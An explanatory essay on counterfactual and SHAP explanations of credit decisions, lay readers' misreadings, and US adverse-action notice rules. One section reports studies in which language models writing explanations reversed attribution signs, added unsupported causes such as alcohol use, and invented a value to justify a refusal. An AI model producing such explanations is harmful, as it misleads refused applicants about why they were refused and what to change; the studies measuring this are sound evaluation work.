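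Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an unscaled distance, and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search raised one student's grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the suggested distance, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

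For the two Black students in the example, the search also changed their race to white. This is evidence that the network relied on race, but the students can't use it as advice. Researchers use the word recourse for a change that a person could make to reverse a decision. In 2019, Berk Ustun and others searched for recourse in linear classifiers by allowing changes only to features that people can act on.

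*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) identifies five kinds of counterfactual explanation, which it divides into necessary and sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons are concise but don't always exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous. Both are generally too hard to compute exactly, except in restricted settings such as models with only yes-or-no features.

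### Recourse and stable explanations

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can always provide both recourse and the nearly identical advice that people with nearly identical applications might expect.

Attributions can be read as directions to increase features with positive attributions and reduce features with negative ones. A method is recourse sensitive if, whenever the person has a change within reach that would achieve their goal, the attributions point towards such a change. It is robust if a small change in the case never makes the attributions jump. A theorem states that, however we measure whether the person has achieved their goal, some continuous model exists for which no method has both properties. This assumes only that the measure depends on the model's outputs before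 and after the change, and that the goal is neither impossible nor already met. Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this one doesn't require the method to be complete or linear.

Their main example is a website that rejects a profile picture if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. Suppose the website requires a difference of at least 3 units in either direction, and the user can change the background by up to 4. If the background is 2 units lighter than the person, the user has to lighten it further, since darkening it by 4 would leave a difference of only 2. If it is 2 units darker, the user has to darken it further.

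The attribution for background brightness must therefore be positive in one case and negative in the other. If it changes smoothly between them, it must be zero at some point. At that point, the explanation gives the user no direction, even though either lightening or darkening the background would change the decision. The attribution can avoid zero only by jumping between positive and negative, which abruptly reverses the advice.

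The researchers tested LIME, SHAP and two gradient methods on such pictures. For one rejected picture, every method gave all the pixels the same value, so none showed the user what to change. For another, the gradient methods and one version of LIME pointed towards a solution.

Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it exists, so their advice can change abruptly. This happens where two different changes that would each lead to approval are equally small. Such cases may be rare, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that many people can be near one, and a small difference in their data would then give them very different advice. Linear classifiers avoid the problem because each refused case has only one nearest approved case. The same is true of other models whose approved cases form a convex region, where every point on a straight line between two approved cases is also approved.

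Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up stability than recourse. They also suggest listing several options instead of one. If Ana's lender lowered its threshold to 50, any two of the three changes would be enough, so she would have three options. A single list of attributions can't present these as alternatives.

### From features to actions

A counterfactual explanation changes some entries on a form and keeps the rest fixed, but people can rarely change one fact about their lives without changing others. Suppose an applicant has a steady job, a low income and high debt, and scores 30. Under the formula, a high income would raise the score to 60. But if the applicant changes employers to earn more, the new job may not count as steady yet, in which case the score would stay at 30. The link between job and income could also help an applicant. If a steady job brought Ana a high income too,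 her score would rise from 20 to 60.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make the same point with income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets their length of employment to zero, so they may still be refused at the recommended income. If they wait for a raise instead, both features increase, and they may need less extra income than recommended.

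Predicting these effects requires a causal model of how an action changes the features. According to Fokkema and colleagues, Karimi and others recommend actions instead of new feature values, use a causal model to work out what each action would change, and limit people by how demanding the actions are. This advice depends on the causal model being correct. If the lender wrongly assumes that a steady job would bring Ana a high income, she could find the job and be refused again with a score of 30.

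Wachter and colleagues chose not to use causal models. They argue that accurate ones are hard to build and explain, and that counterfactuals can help people find errors in their data without them. The second argument is sound, because if the lender has recorded Ana's job incorrectly, correcting that entry doesn't change her income. But the argument doesn't apply to advice about what she should do next, because finding a job might change her income.

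Barocas and colleagues identify three further assumptions behind explanations that highlight a few features. One is that the training data can be used to compare changes to different features. In one lender's data, $5,000 of extra income might be equivalent to another year in a job, while in a competitor's data the equivalent might be $10,000. Neither figure reflects how much time, money or effort an applicant would need to make the change, which varies from person to person.

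Another assumption is that the features matter only for this decision. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in the old one to improve a credit application. Explanations also rarely mention what a person should leave unchanged. An applicant told to increase her income and reduce her debt might also change jobs, without knowing that the lender considers length of employment.

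Finally, the advice assumes that the model will stay the same. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who follows the advice may face a different formula when they apply again. Wachter and colleagues have proposed that lenders should honour a counterfactual as a promise, even if the model has changed. Moving towards the recommended value may also reduce an applicant's chances. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone could overshoot. Loans also differ in their interest rates, so advice on how to get an expensive loan may be of little use to somebody who would accept only a cheap one. A lender could choose to explain how to get the loan that earns it the most.

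Counterfactuals can also hide the influence of features that nobody can change, such as race, which attributions might reveal. A search for the easiest change will avoid these features even if they strongly affected the decision, so the applicant could believe that the outcome had been under their control. Barocas and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations that help people get a different result from explanations that justify the result they got.

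Offering people more options would solve some of these problems, because they could choose the one that suits their circumstances. But each option reveals part of the model, which lenders usually want to keep secret. For Ana's lender, a complete set of options would be the eight rows of scores she could reach, and anyone with them could work out the whole formula.

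## How people affected by a decision read attributions

A developer who doubts an attribution can rerun the model and look at other cases. Ana, who was refused a loan, has only one explanation, and she may have to use it to decide whether to challenge the lender, apply again or give up. Professional users such as doctors and loan officers know the subject and see many explanations, but they may not know how SHAP or LIME works. Even experienced machine learning engineers struggled to interpret SHAP's charts and often took them at face value in research by Kaur and others, cited in Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* (2021).

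### People who stand in for applicants

In the main experiments with lay readers, participants read explanations of decisions about other people. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning but had all applied for a credit card. They then ran an online study with 316 others. Both groups read explanations of other people's requests for a higher credit limit. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people how a model had judged seven loan applicants. Most were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. Chromik's 16 participants played the role of a private lender.

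Mistakes about what a chart can show probably carry over to real applicants, because the chart looks the same whoever it concerns, but attitudes carry over less well. After each case, Kaufman and colleagues asked participants whether the model would probably lend to them too. Trust was 1.26 standard deviations higher among those who expected a loan, or who expected a refusal and thought it right, than among those who expected a refusal and disagreed with it. Changing the chart in their controlled experiments moved trust by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. A refused applicant who disagrees with the decision belongs to the group that trusted the model least, so an average over all participants may overstate how much a refused applicant would trust it. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the trust or the expectation came first, since people who already trust a model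 may also expect it to treat them well.

The experiments were also easier than real life in some ways. Xuan and colleagues kept only six of the 23 features in their credit data. Kaufman and colleagues used five, and began with a tutorial about a model that predicts whether someone needs a coat. But a person with a loan at stake may study an explanation more carefully than a participant paid for 15 minutes.

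### What readers take from a chart and what they add

In the interviews, each participant looked at a SHAP explanation for an applicant called Alex, who had a score of 31. Xuan and colleagues asked which three features had affected the score most, and whether a particular feature had raised or lowered it. Participants generally answered correctly, since the chart shows both answers.

The next two questions were what would happen to the score if one feature increased and what Alex could change to reach a score of 50. The chart didn't contain the answer to either, but participants rarely said so. Four treated the sign and size of an attribution as the effect of increasing the feature. Three took the signs as directions for what Alex should change. One of them reasoned that because three features had negative attributions, their values must be low and Alex should raise them. By the same reasoning,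 Ana should borrow more because her debt has an attribution of −10.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky". The chart hides how the method works, but readers need those details to recognize when a question is outside the chart's scope. Without them, readers fill the gap with their own assumptions and arrive at answers that seem plausible to them.

In the online study, one group of 54 people saw only SHAP charts, with a brief note on what they show. They were right on 67.6% of the questions that the chart could answer, but on the others they chose "cannot tell from this explanation" only 28.7% of the time. Other groups could type questions to a chatbot, and 77.5% of these questions went beyond the explanation they were shown. For SHAP, the most common such question was what the applicant should change. People want advice from an explanation, so it isn't surprising that they mistake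 the pushes for advice.

Readers also assume that one person's attributions apply to everybody. In a 2021 study by Chromik and others, cited by Xuan and colleagues, participants generalised explanations of single cases to the whole model. Chromik and others linked this to the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism better than they do. In the 2026 interviews, all nine participants made the same mistake with another chart, which plots how one applicant's score would change as one feature varies. They assumed that Alex's curves would hold for other applicants.

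Ana's low income gets −7.5. Someone who learned from her explanation that a low income lowers the score by 7.5 points would be wrong about an applicant with the same income and debt but a steady job. That applicant gets −12.5 for income, because they would have had the bonus if their income had been high.

Replacing SHAP with a counterfactual explanation removes some of these errors and creates others. Seven of the nine interviewees thought that the features in the smallest change that would reverse the decision had mattered most to the original score. For Ana, that change is to a high income and a steady job, so these seven would have concluded that her debt mattered less, although it has her largest attribution.

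### Causes and proof of fairness

It is harder to say how often people read a push as a cause in the world, because the questions in these experiments were about the model's behaviour, not about why people default or fall ill. The clearest examples come from texts that language models wrote to accompany SHAP charts. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) had GPT-4o explain why a model predicted liver disease for one patient. The chart showed a push of +0.20 for a liver enzyme, and GPT-4o added that the enzyme level might indicate liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The predictive model had only laboratory results and demographic data, so nothing in the SHAP values supported the remark about drinking, but a patient could easily take it for part of the explanation.

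The evidence about fairness is indirect too. Kaufman and colleagues compared a biased loan model with one they had trained to treat men and women, and older and younger people, alike. Some participants thought the fair model also discriminated, simply because sex and age were among its features. All 19 non-binary participants in the surveys considered both models discriminatory, though this may have been because the data recorded only two sexes.

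If people judge fairness by whether a sensitive feature appears in the list, they are also likely to make the opposite mistake and take its absence, or an attribution of 0, as a sign that the model treats everyone equally. None of these experiments tested that directly. The mistake would be serious in the case of the lender described earlier, whose income requirement excludes an entire ethnic group, because the group's members could not tell from marginal attributions that this was happening.

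### Baselines, colours and technical names

Kaufman and colleagues asked participants which parts of the charts had helped them most and least to understand the model. Colour was among the most helpful parts for 186 people and among the least helpful for 31. The baseline was among the most helpful for 16 people and among the least helpful for 52.

The baseline is hard to grasp because it is an average, not any one applicant's score or the 60 points Ana needed. To make sense of her baseline of 45, she has to know whose scores were averaged. Some software labels the baseline the "bias value", which a refused applicant could reasonably read as an admission of prejudice.

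Language models have had trouble with it as well. When Dwiyanti and colleagues gave SHAP charts to ChatGPT, it sometimes confused the baseline, which the chart labels E[f(X)], with the prediction, f(x). In Ana's case, this would mean telling her she had scored 45. The researchers added definitions of both symbols to their standing instructions.

A person can do well on a comprehension test without understanding the baseline. In their test, Kaufman and colleagues asked whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most influence, and which features pushed towards yes or no. Someone could answer all of these questions correctly in Ana's case and still think that her −10 for debt was the lender's full deduction.

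SHAP uses red for upward pushes, which participants found counterintuitive in a chart about loan approval, where a higher output is better for the applicant. If the lender's model predicted the risk of default instead, Ana's blue bars would turn red. Kaufman and colleagues switched to purple and green for their later charts.

Readers can get stuck on unfamiliar feature names before they reach the numbers. Five laypeople and two doctors rated how well they understood the liver model's SHAP charts on a scale from 1 to 5. The laypeople averaged 1.55 and the doctors averaged 3.25. The groups were tiny, but both saw the same charts, and the doctors already knew what AST and GGT were.

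Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, took lay people's understanding into account when choosing features, before training the model. They collected about 30 lay ratings of how well people understood each feature in two datasets, one on customers who leave a telephone company and one on the physical signs of smoking. They then trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable ones from a longer list of informative features. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and serum creatinine.

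Using the understandable features instead of the informative ones barely changed accuracy. The smoking model's balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for smokers and for non-smokers, was 75.4% with the informative features and 75.5% with the understandable ones. But limiting the model to five features may itself have lowered accuracy, since a similar model with all 24 averaged 83.1%.

Sixty people then compared short texts based on the two models' SHAP values and picked the one they understood better. They chose the text with understandable features in 200 of 300 comparisons for the smoking data and 185 of 300 for the telephone data. Another 59 people rated the texts one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The average ratings of the two kinds of text differed by only 0.08 and 1.03 points, too little to be statistically significant. The second test is closer to what happens to an applicant,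 who gets only one text. Neither test checked whether readers had understood the texts correctly.

### Feeling that one has understood

Many studies ask people only whether an explanation was clear, but their answers are a weak guide to whether they understood it. In the 2025 study by Kaufman and colleagues, the correlation between how well people felt they understood and how they scored on a comprehension test was 0.33, so felt understanding accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores.

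Chromik's 2021 study compared how well participants thought they understood a model with how well they could predict its output. Participants used an interactive display called SHAPRap, which showed SHAP values for many loan requests in a coloured table, next to charts of how each feature value had affected other predictions. Short texts appeared under the mouse pointer. After exploring the display for 10 to 15 minutes, participants rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7 and then predicted the model's output for six loan requests.

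Eleven of the 16 participants rated their own understanding at 4 or higher, where 4 meant that they understood which features mattered more than others. Only six of those eleven did better than random guessing in the quiz. Six of the 16 did worse than random guessing. One participant understood what the charts represented but found it hard to apply them to the applicants. The exact proportions mean little with only 16 people and six loan requests. All the participants had a graduate degree, so a typical group of applicants might do worse.

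By contrast, Xuan and colleagues found that people who had practised with their chatbot did far better in the test than people who had seen only the chart, but didn't rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. A lender who asked customers whether its explanations were clear would therefore miss both a failure like the one in Chromik's study and an improvement like this one.

### More explanations and a chatbot that corrects

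If one chart leaves some questions unanswered, an obvious remedy is to show several explanations. In the second stage of their interviews, Xuan and colleagues showed the SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and the curves for single features on one screen. Together these contained the answers to all four questions about Alex.

Participants mostly settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for everything. One had already judged feature importance from the slope of the curves, even though these curves can't establish it. When the SHAP chart happened to agree, the participant took this as confirmation that the method was sound. Another couldn't see what the increases and decreases in the SHAP chart were for, and ignored the chart.

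A chatbot that answered each question with the right type of explanation didn't correct these beliefs either. People got the information they asked for, but nobody told them why the first chart couldn't have provided it.

The researchers therefore built a chatbot that first checks whether the displayed explanation can answer the question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. A language model handles the conversation, while ordinary software calculates the attributions and draws the charts, so the language model can't invent the numbers. The online study compared this chatbot with one that only pointed out what the chart couldn't show, and with no chatbot. The figures below are for SHAP charts.

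| What the group used beforehand | Correct when the chart had the answer | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and brief note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
| Chatbot that points out the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% |

Nobody could use the chatbot during the test, which concerned two new applicants, so the results reflect what people had learned. Part of the gain may have come simply from learning that "cannot tell" is often the right answer. That can't be all of it, because people also improved on the questions that the chart did answer. The chatbot groups had to ask at least ten questions beforehand and spent over five minutes longer on the study, and no group spent the same time on some other form of practice. (The paper's overall scores for the first and last groups are four to five points higher than these two columns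 imply, given four answerable and six unanswerable questions.)

Even after this training, people gave a definite answer to a third of the questions that had none. Such training is also a lot to ask of an applicant. The participants were paid for their time, had a tutor, and were tested straight after the lesson. Still, the comparison suggests that a written notice could be improved more simply by following the same two steps. It would state that the numbers don't show what would change the decision, then explain what would. Xuan and colleagues didn't test a fixed statement like this, and their chatbot had the advantage of answering a question the reader had just asked.

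### Explanations written by language models

Turning SHAP values into prose is attractive because most people would rather read a paragraph than a chart. Dwiyanti and colleagues wrote a package that sends GPT the SHAP values along with plain names for the features, descriptions of what they measure, and background on the model. The package can also set the language of the text and adapt it to the reader's level.

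The seven people in the evaluation rated three versions. The five laypeople gave the chart alone an average rating of 1.55, compared with 2.64 when it came with text from an ordinary request to ChatGPT and 3.28 when it came with the package's text. Their confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8. The doctors' ratings rose much less between the two kinds of text, and they asked for shorter texts. The study didn't test comprehension, so it can't show whether the laypeople's extra confidence was justified. One of the package's texts contained the remark about alcohol.

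Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, checked whether such texts match the SHAP values. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, on credit, employment, school performance and law school admission. Five language models wrote a text for each decision, given the person's data, the three largest attributions with their signs, and typical values among people who had got a favourable result. Another language model extracted the claims from each text for comparison with the original numbers. In a manual check of 100 texts, its extraction was fully correct for 94.

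Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the most accurate text, with the right sign for 98.6% of the attributions. The figure was 94.4% for GPT-4.1 and 71.2% for GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model. In 86% of the errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements "plausible falsehoods".

Sign errors occur mainly when an attribution contradicts common sense. In the credit data, having no checking account or a credit history labelled "critical" sometimes counted in the applicant's favour, and GPT-4o mini never described such cases correctly. An odd sign can be a reason to examine the model, as with the capital gain in the SHAP documentation. A text that reverses the sign would hide this and might lead the applicant to change something that had been helping their application.

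Some texts even misstated the facts. GPT-4o mini told employees who had received job offers from other companies that they had received few offers, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. The model made up a value that seemed to justify the bad result when none of the real values did.

These errors affect some groups more than others. In the employment data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed the sign in 37 of 39 cases. Twice as many women as men had this amount of experience. As a result, the text gave the most important feature the right sign for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men. The language model made the same mistake for both sexes, so hiding the employee's sex from it wouldn't have helped.

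Other differences arose when the researchers told the language models a protected trait, such as race or sex. Given the applicants' race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white applicants, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. This was accurate, since the prediction model used neither, but the reassurance took up space in texts limited to 250 words. Texts for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three, about half the share mentioned when the researchers withheld race. In the school data, GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls, and the difference disappeared when the researchers withheld the student's sex.

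Only the two most accurate language models, with protected traits withheld, showed no significant differences between groups. With 100 cases per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences. A lender who wants to keep applicants' data on its own computers may have to use a smaller, less accurate model instead.

Comparison with approved applicants raises a separate problem. In one of the texts, an applicant reads that the requested 48 months is far longer than the average of about 18 months among those approved. That is easier to understand than a push from a baseline, and it is probably closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. But the comparison doesn't explain the SHAP values if they were computed against a different reference population. Debt, for example, has Ana's largest attribution against all applicants but her smallest against approved ones. A text that ranked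 her attributions against all applicants but compared her with approved ones could mislead her even if every sentence were correct.

### Trust in a biased model

Whether explanations persuade people without informing them depends partly on what there is to learn about the model. Kaufman and colleagues used a badly biased loan model, which recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Six groups of about 75 people saw its decisions on the same seven applicants, and each group saw a different chart.

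Two charts came from SHAP and one from LIME. ELI5 lists the attributions in a coloured table. Ceteris-paribus profiles use a curve for each feature to show how the output changes when only that feature changes. Anchors give a rule, a set of conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction. The researchers kept the order and size of the contributions the same in every chart, using SHAP's order, so the results for the LIME group test how LIME draws its chart, not its regression.

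| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 table | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28), and perceived bias accounts for nearly all of this. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each extra point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a drop of 0.63 points in trust for each point of comprehension. Once the researchers controlled for perceived bias, comprehension had no significant effect on trust.

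The low comprehension scores for the last two charts should be read with some caution, because participants had to say which feature mattered most, and ceteris-paribus profiles aren't designed to show that. Kaufman and colleagues taught participants to estimate it from how much each curve moved. Xuan and colleagues count the same inference, from nearly the same chart, as a mistake. The two teams therefore disagree about what a correct reading is, and part of the gap between 24 and 40 comes from the questions.

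Three controlled experiments give firmer support. In the first, adding explicit numbers to the ceteris-paribus profiles increased comprehension and perceived bias and reduced trust. In the second, people trusted the fair model more than the biased one when both came with a clear chart. A good explanation should have this effect, but the fair model was also a different type of model and may have differed in other ways.

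The worrying result came from the third experiment, in which the researchers kept the biased model and changed only the display. One version showed extra curves when the user pointed at a feature, and the other had less on the screen. Comprehension was almost the same, but people who saw the busier version perceived less bias and trusted the model more. The effects were small, at 0.27 and 0.20 standard deviations, but they show that a display can increase trust in an unfair model without giving people any reassuring information about it.

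So the charts informed people, and what they learned made them trust the model less. An explanation can also persuade without informing, and a fluent text that gets the sign of a feature's contribution wrong may be more likely to do this than a crowded chart. Nobody in these experiments read such a text about their own refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues leave open whether the errors they found would affect how applicants understand or contest a decision.

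None of these experiments recorded whether anyone complained or appealed, and trust is only a rough guide to what a refused applicant will do. If the trust results do carry over to complaints and appeals, a lender that wants fewer appeals has a reason to prefer a display that makes bias harder to see, and customers might still rate that display as clear.

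## Attributions as the stated reasons for a refusal

A US lender that refuses Ana has 30 days to give her its reasons in writing or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons are part of an adverse action notice and can be a few short phrases. If the lender uses a complex model, attributions are an obvious way to pick those phrases. But the lender must make several more choices to turn attributions into the wording of a notice, and each can change what Ana reads.

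### What US law requires

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for a refusal, and Regulation B contains the detailed rules. Cohen, in *Lenders that turn down a credit application must say so*, explains that applicants who get no reasons with the refusal have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Ana's lender can't just tell her that she missed its qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

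The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the regulation and an official commentary on it. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system may name only factors that the system scores. It may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what that factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with creditworthiness. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the regulation defines a principal reason well.

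*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes of requiring lenders to explain their decisions. The requirement should make lenders less likely to discriminate, and it should show applicants where they fell short, so that they can improve or correct an error.

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. The first, from 2022, confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must give applicants accurate reasons, just as other lenders must. The second, from 2023, told lenders not to rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms if the listed reasons didn't specifically and accurately match the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons because that duty comes from the Act and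 the regulation.

The CFPB has since amended Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed the "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected trait. The National Law Review's *ECOA’s Safe Harbor* reports that advocacy groups sued shortly before the rule took effect, but that the court did not suspend it. Two more organisations sued on 29 October, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) says the amended rule was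 still in force on 8 November.

The amendment affects what a notice can reveal. The lender in the earlier example, whose income requirement excluded an entire ethnic group, could truthfully give "income" as the reason for every refusal. Under the amended regulation, the effect on the group is no longer a violation by itself.

### From three attributions to a few words

The lender first has to choose a comparison group. In the commentary's two example methods, the lender compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for either applicants at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants. It then names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short of that average. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either example.

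Both examples depend on each factor having its own score. In the loan formula, the 20-point bonus belongs to income and job together, so the lender needs a way to divide it between them, such as the Shapley formula.

| Ana compared with | Income | Job | Debt | Two-reason notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all applicants | −7.5 | −7.5 | −10 | debt, and either income or job |
| applicants at the passing score of 60 | −20 | −20 | 0 | income and job |
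| all approved applicants | −20 | −20 | −10 | income and job |
| approved applicants without high debt | −20 | −20 | −20 | any two |

The first two rows follow the commentary's two examples. A lender could defend either notice, even though debt is the main reason in one and isn't a reason in the other. They differ because everyone who scores exactly 60 also has high debt.

The choice of value function when computing attributions has legal consequences. The conditional value function can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, like the postcode that always matched income. A lender that put "postcode" in the notice would be naming a factor that its system doesn't score, which the commentary forbids. The marginal value function avoids this problem. Sampling is another source of error, since repeated runs can put different factors at the top of the list.

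Lenders often group related features before ranking them. If Ana's lender combined income and job into "employment and earnings", the group would get −15 against all applicants and rank ahead of debt at −10, with no change to her application or the model.

Some features have to be grouped. On a credit card, for example, utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so changing only one of the three produces an impossible record. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) therefore treats them as one block. But the block's attribution doesn't show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them, and the lender has to name one to give a specific reason.

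They also warn against computing attributions for single features and then adding them up, because the total can differ from the group's attribution. In the earlier model, which returns 1 only if all three features are present, each feature gets ⅓, so two of them add up to ⅔. If those two are treated as one group from the start, the only players are the group and the third feature, and each gets ½.

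Then the lender ranks the factors and shortens the list. If Ana's lender compared her with all applicants and gave only one reason, that reason would be debt. But her low income and her lack of a steady job each guarantee her refusal, whatever her debt. The commentary requires a lender whose system automatically refuses people because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, to disclose that fact. The loan formula has no explicit rule for automatic refusal, but it behaves as if it had two, one for low income and one for lacking a steady job.

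The last step is to put the factors into words, which the commentary allows to be very brief. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". This shorter wording omits the attribution's sign, size and comparison group.

One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants has an oldest account that is 294 months old, more than 24 years. In a comparison with a broad sample of applicants who narrowly passed, the age of the credit file is the second-largest factor against this person. The researchers had designed their data so that a young file lowers the risk for people who use much of their available credit. A notice citing "length of credit history" would be accurate and would meet the commentary's standard for wording, but the applicant would almost certainly take it to mean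 that the history was too short.

One remedy is to make the model monotone, so that increasing a feature can move the score in only one direction. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) tested neural networks and XGBoost models with and without this constraint. It reports that consumers got "nonsensical" explanations from the unconstrained models in every case, and explanations they could act on from the monotone ones. A monotone model would have prevented the misunderstanding about the credit file, but it wouldn't settle which reason ranks first. The loan formula is monotone in all three features, and its leading reason still depends on the comparison group.

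### Baseline Shapley for refusals

Nair, Feng and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing the reasons while working at the US bank Wells Fargo, and described it in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure uses Baseline Shapley (B-Shap), the single-reference version of the Shapley value. The lender picks an approved applicant, real or constructed, as the reference, and divides the difference between that applicant's score and the refused applicant's score among the features.

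For a model with two features and an interaction, b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂, the first feature gets

E₁ = b₁(x₁ᴰ − x₁ᴬ) + ½b₁₂(x₁ᴰ − x₁ᴬ)(x₂ᴰ + x₂ᴬ),

where D marks the declined applicant and A the approved one. The first term is the feature's own effect. The second is its share of the interaction, calculated with the other feature halfway between the two applicants. For Ana's income, with an approved reference who has a high income and a steady job, this is 10 × (−1) + ½ × 20 × (−1) × (0 + 1) = −20.

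The procedure takes little computation because it doesn't average over a population. If the model is a sum of parts that each depend on two features, each part needs only four evaluations. Ten features form 45 pairs, so the total is 180. Nair and colleagues rejected LIME for this purpose because a straight-line fit around the declined applicant may be wrong for an approved one.

Nair and colleagues discuss several possible references. Lenders commonly use the best or nearly the best value of every feature, but they consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The approved point nearest the applicant would show the smallest change needed for approval. However, the boundary between approval and refusal is itself an estimate, and a lender might struggle to explain to its customers why each had a different reference. Another option is the nearest point that the applicant could reach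 by changing only some features.

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open and note that their method works with any reference. The attributions do sum exactly whichever reference the lender picks, but an exact sum doesn't show that the reference is suitable.

### Which of these choices the law supports

Shanklin and colleagues asked what definition of a good notice is implicit in B-Shap, and whether the law supports it. They restated the procedure as a test that replaces some of the applicant's factors with those of the reference and records how much the score improves. A notice does well on the test if the improvement tends to be large when the replaced factors include those listed in the notice.

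Here is the test for two possible notices to Ana, with an applicant at the passing score of 60 as the reference.

| Factors swapped | Improvement | Share of "income, job" swapped | Share of "income, debt" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 10 | ½ | ½ |
| job | 10 | ½ | 0 |
| debt | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| income, job | 40 | 1 | ½ |
| income, debt | 10 | ½ | 1 |
| job, debt | 10 | ½ | ½ |

The correlation between the improvement and the share swapped is 0.93 for the notice naming income and job, and 0 for the one naming income and debt. With more than three factors, the test weights the swaps by the Shapley kernel. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this test always ranks notices of the same length in the same order as the average B-Shap contribution of their named factors.

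They find that the law gives fairly clear guidance on the choice of reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with an approved applicant. The commentary's first example uses applicants at or just above the passing score. An applicant who wants to improve needs to know what separated them from the people who narrowly passed, not from the best customers. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature.

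This is a good argument for using the second row of Ana's table rather than the first. It doesn't show that the law requires the second row, because the commentary's other example compares the applicant with everybody.

Splitting joint effects is harder to justify. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose short credit history and high utilization raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap splits the 4 equally, so history and utilization get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilization would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the lender had recorded the utilization wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

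Shanklin and colleagues point out a flaw in ranking factors by how much the score would improve if only that factor changed. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place. Ana's lost bonus is an example. With a reference applicant who doesn't have high debt, the ranking would put her debt first, even though she doesn't need to change it.

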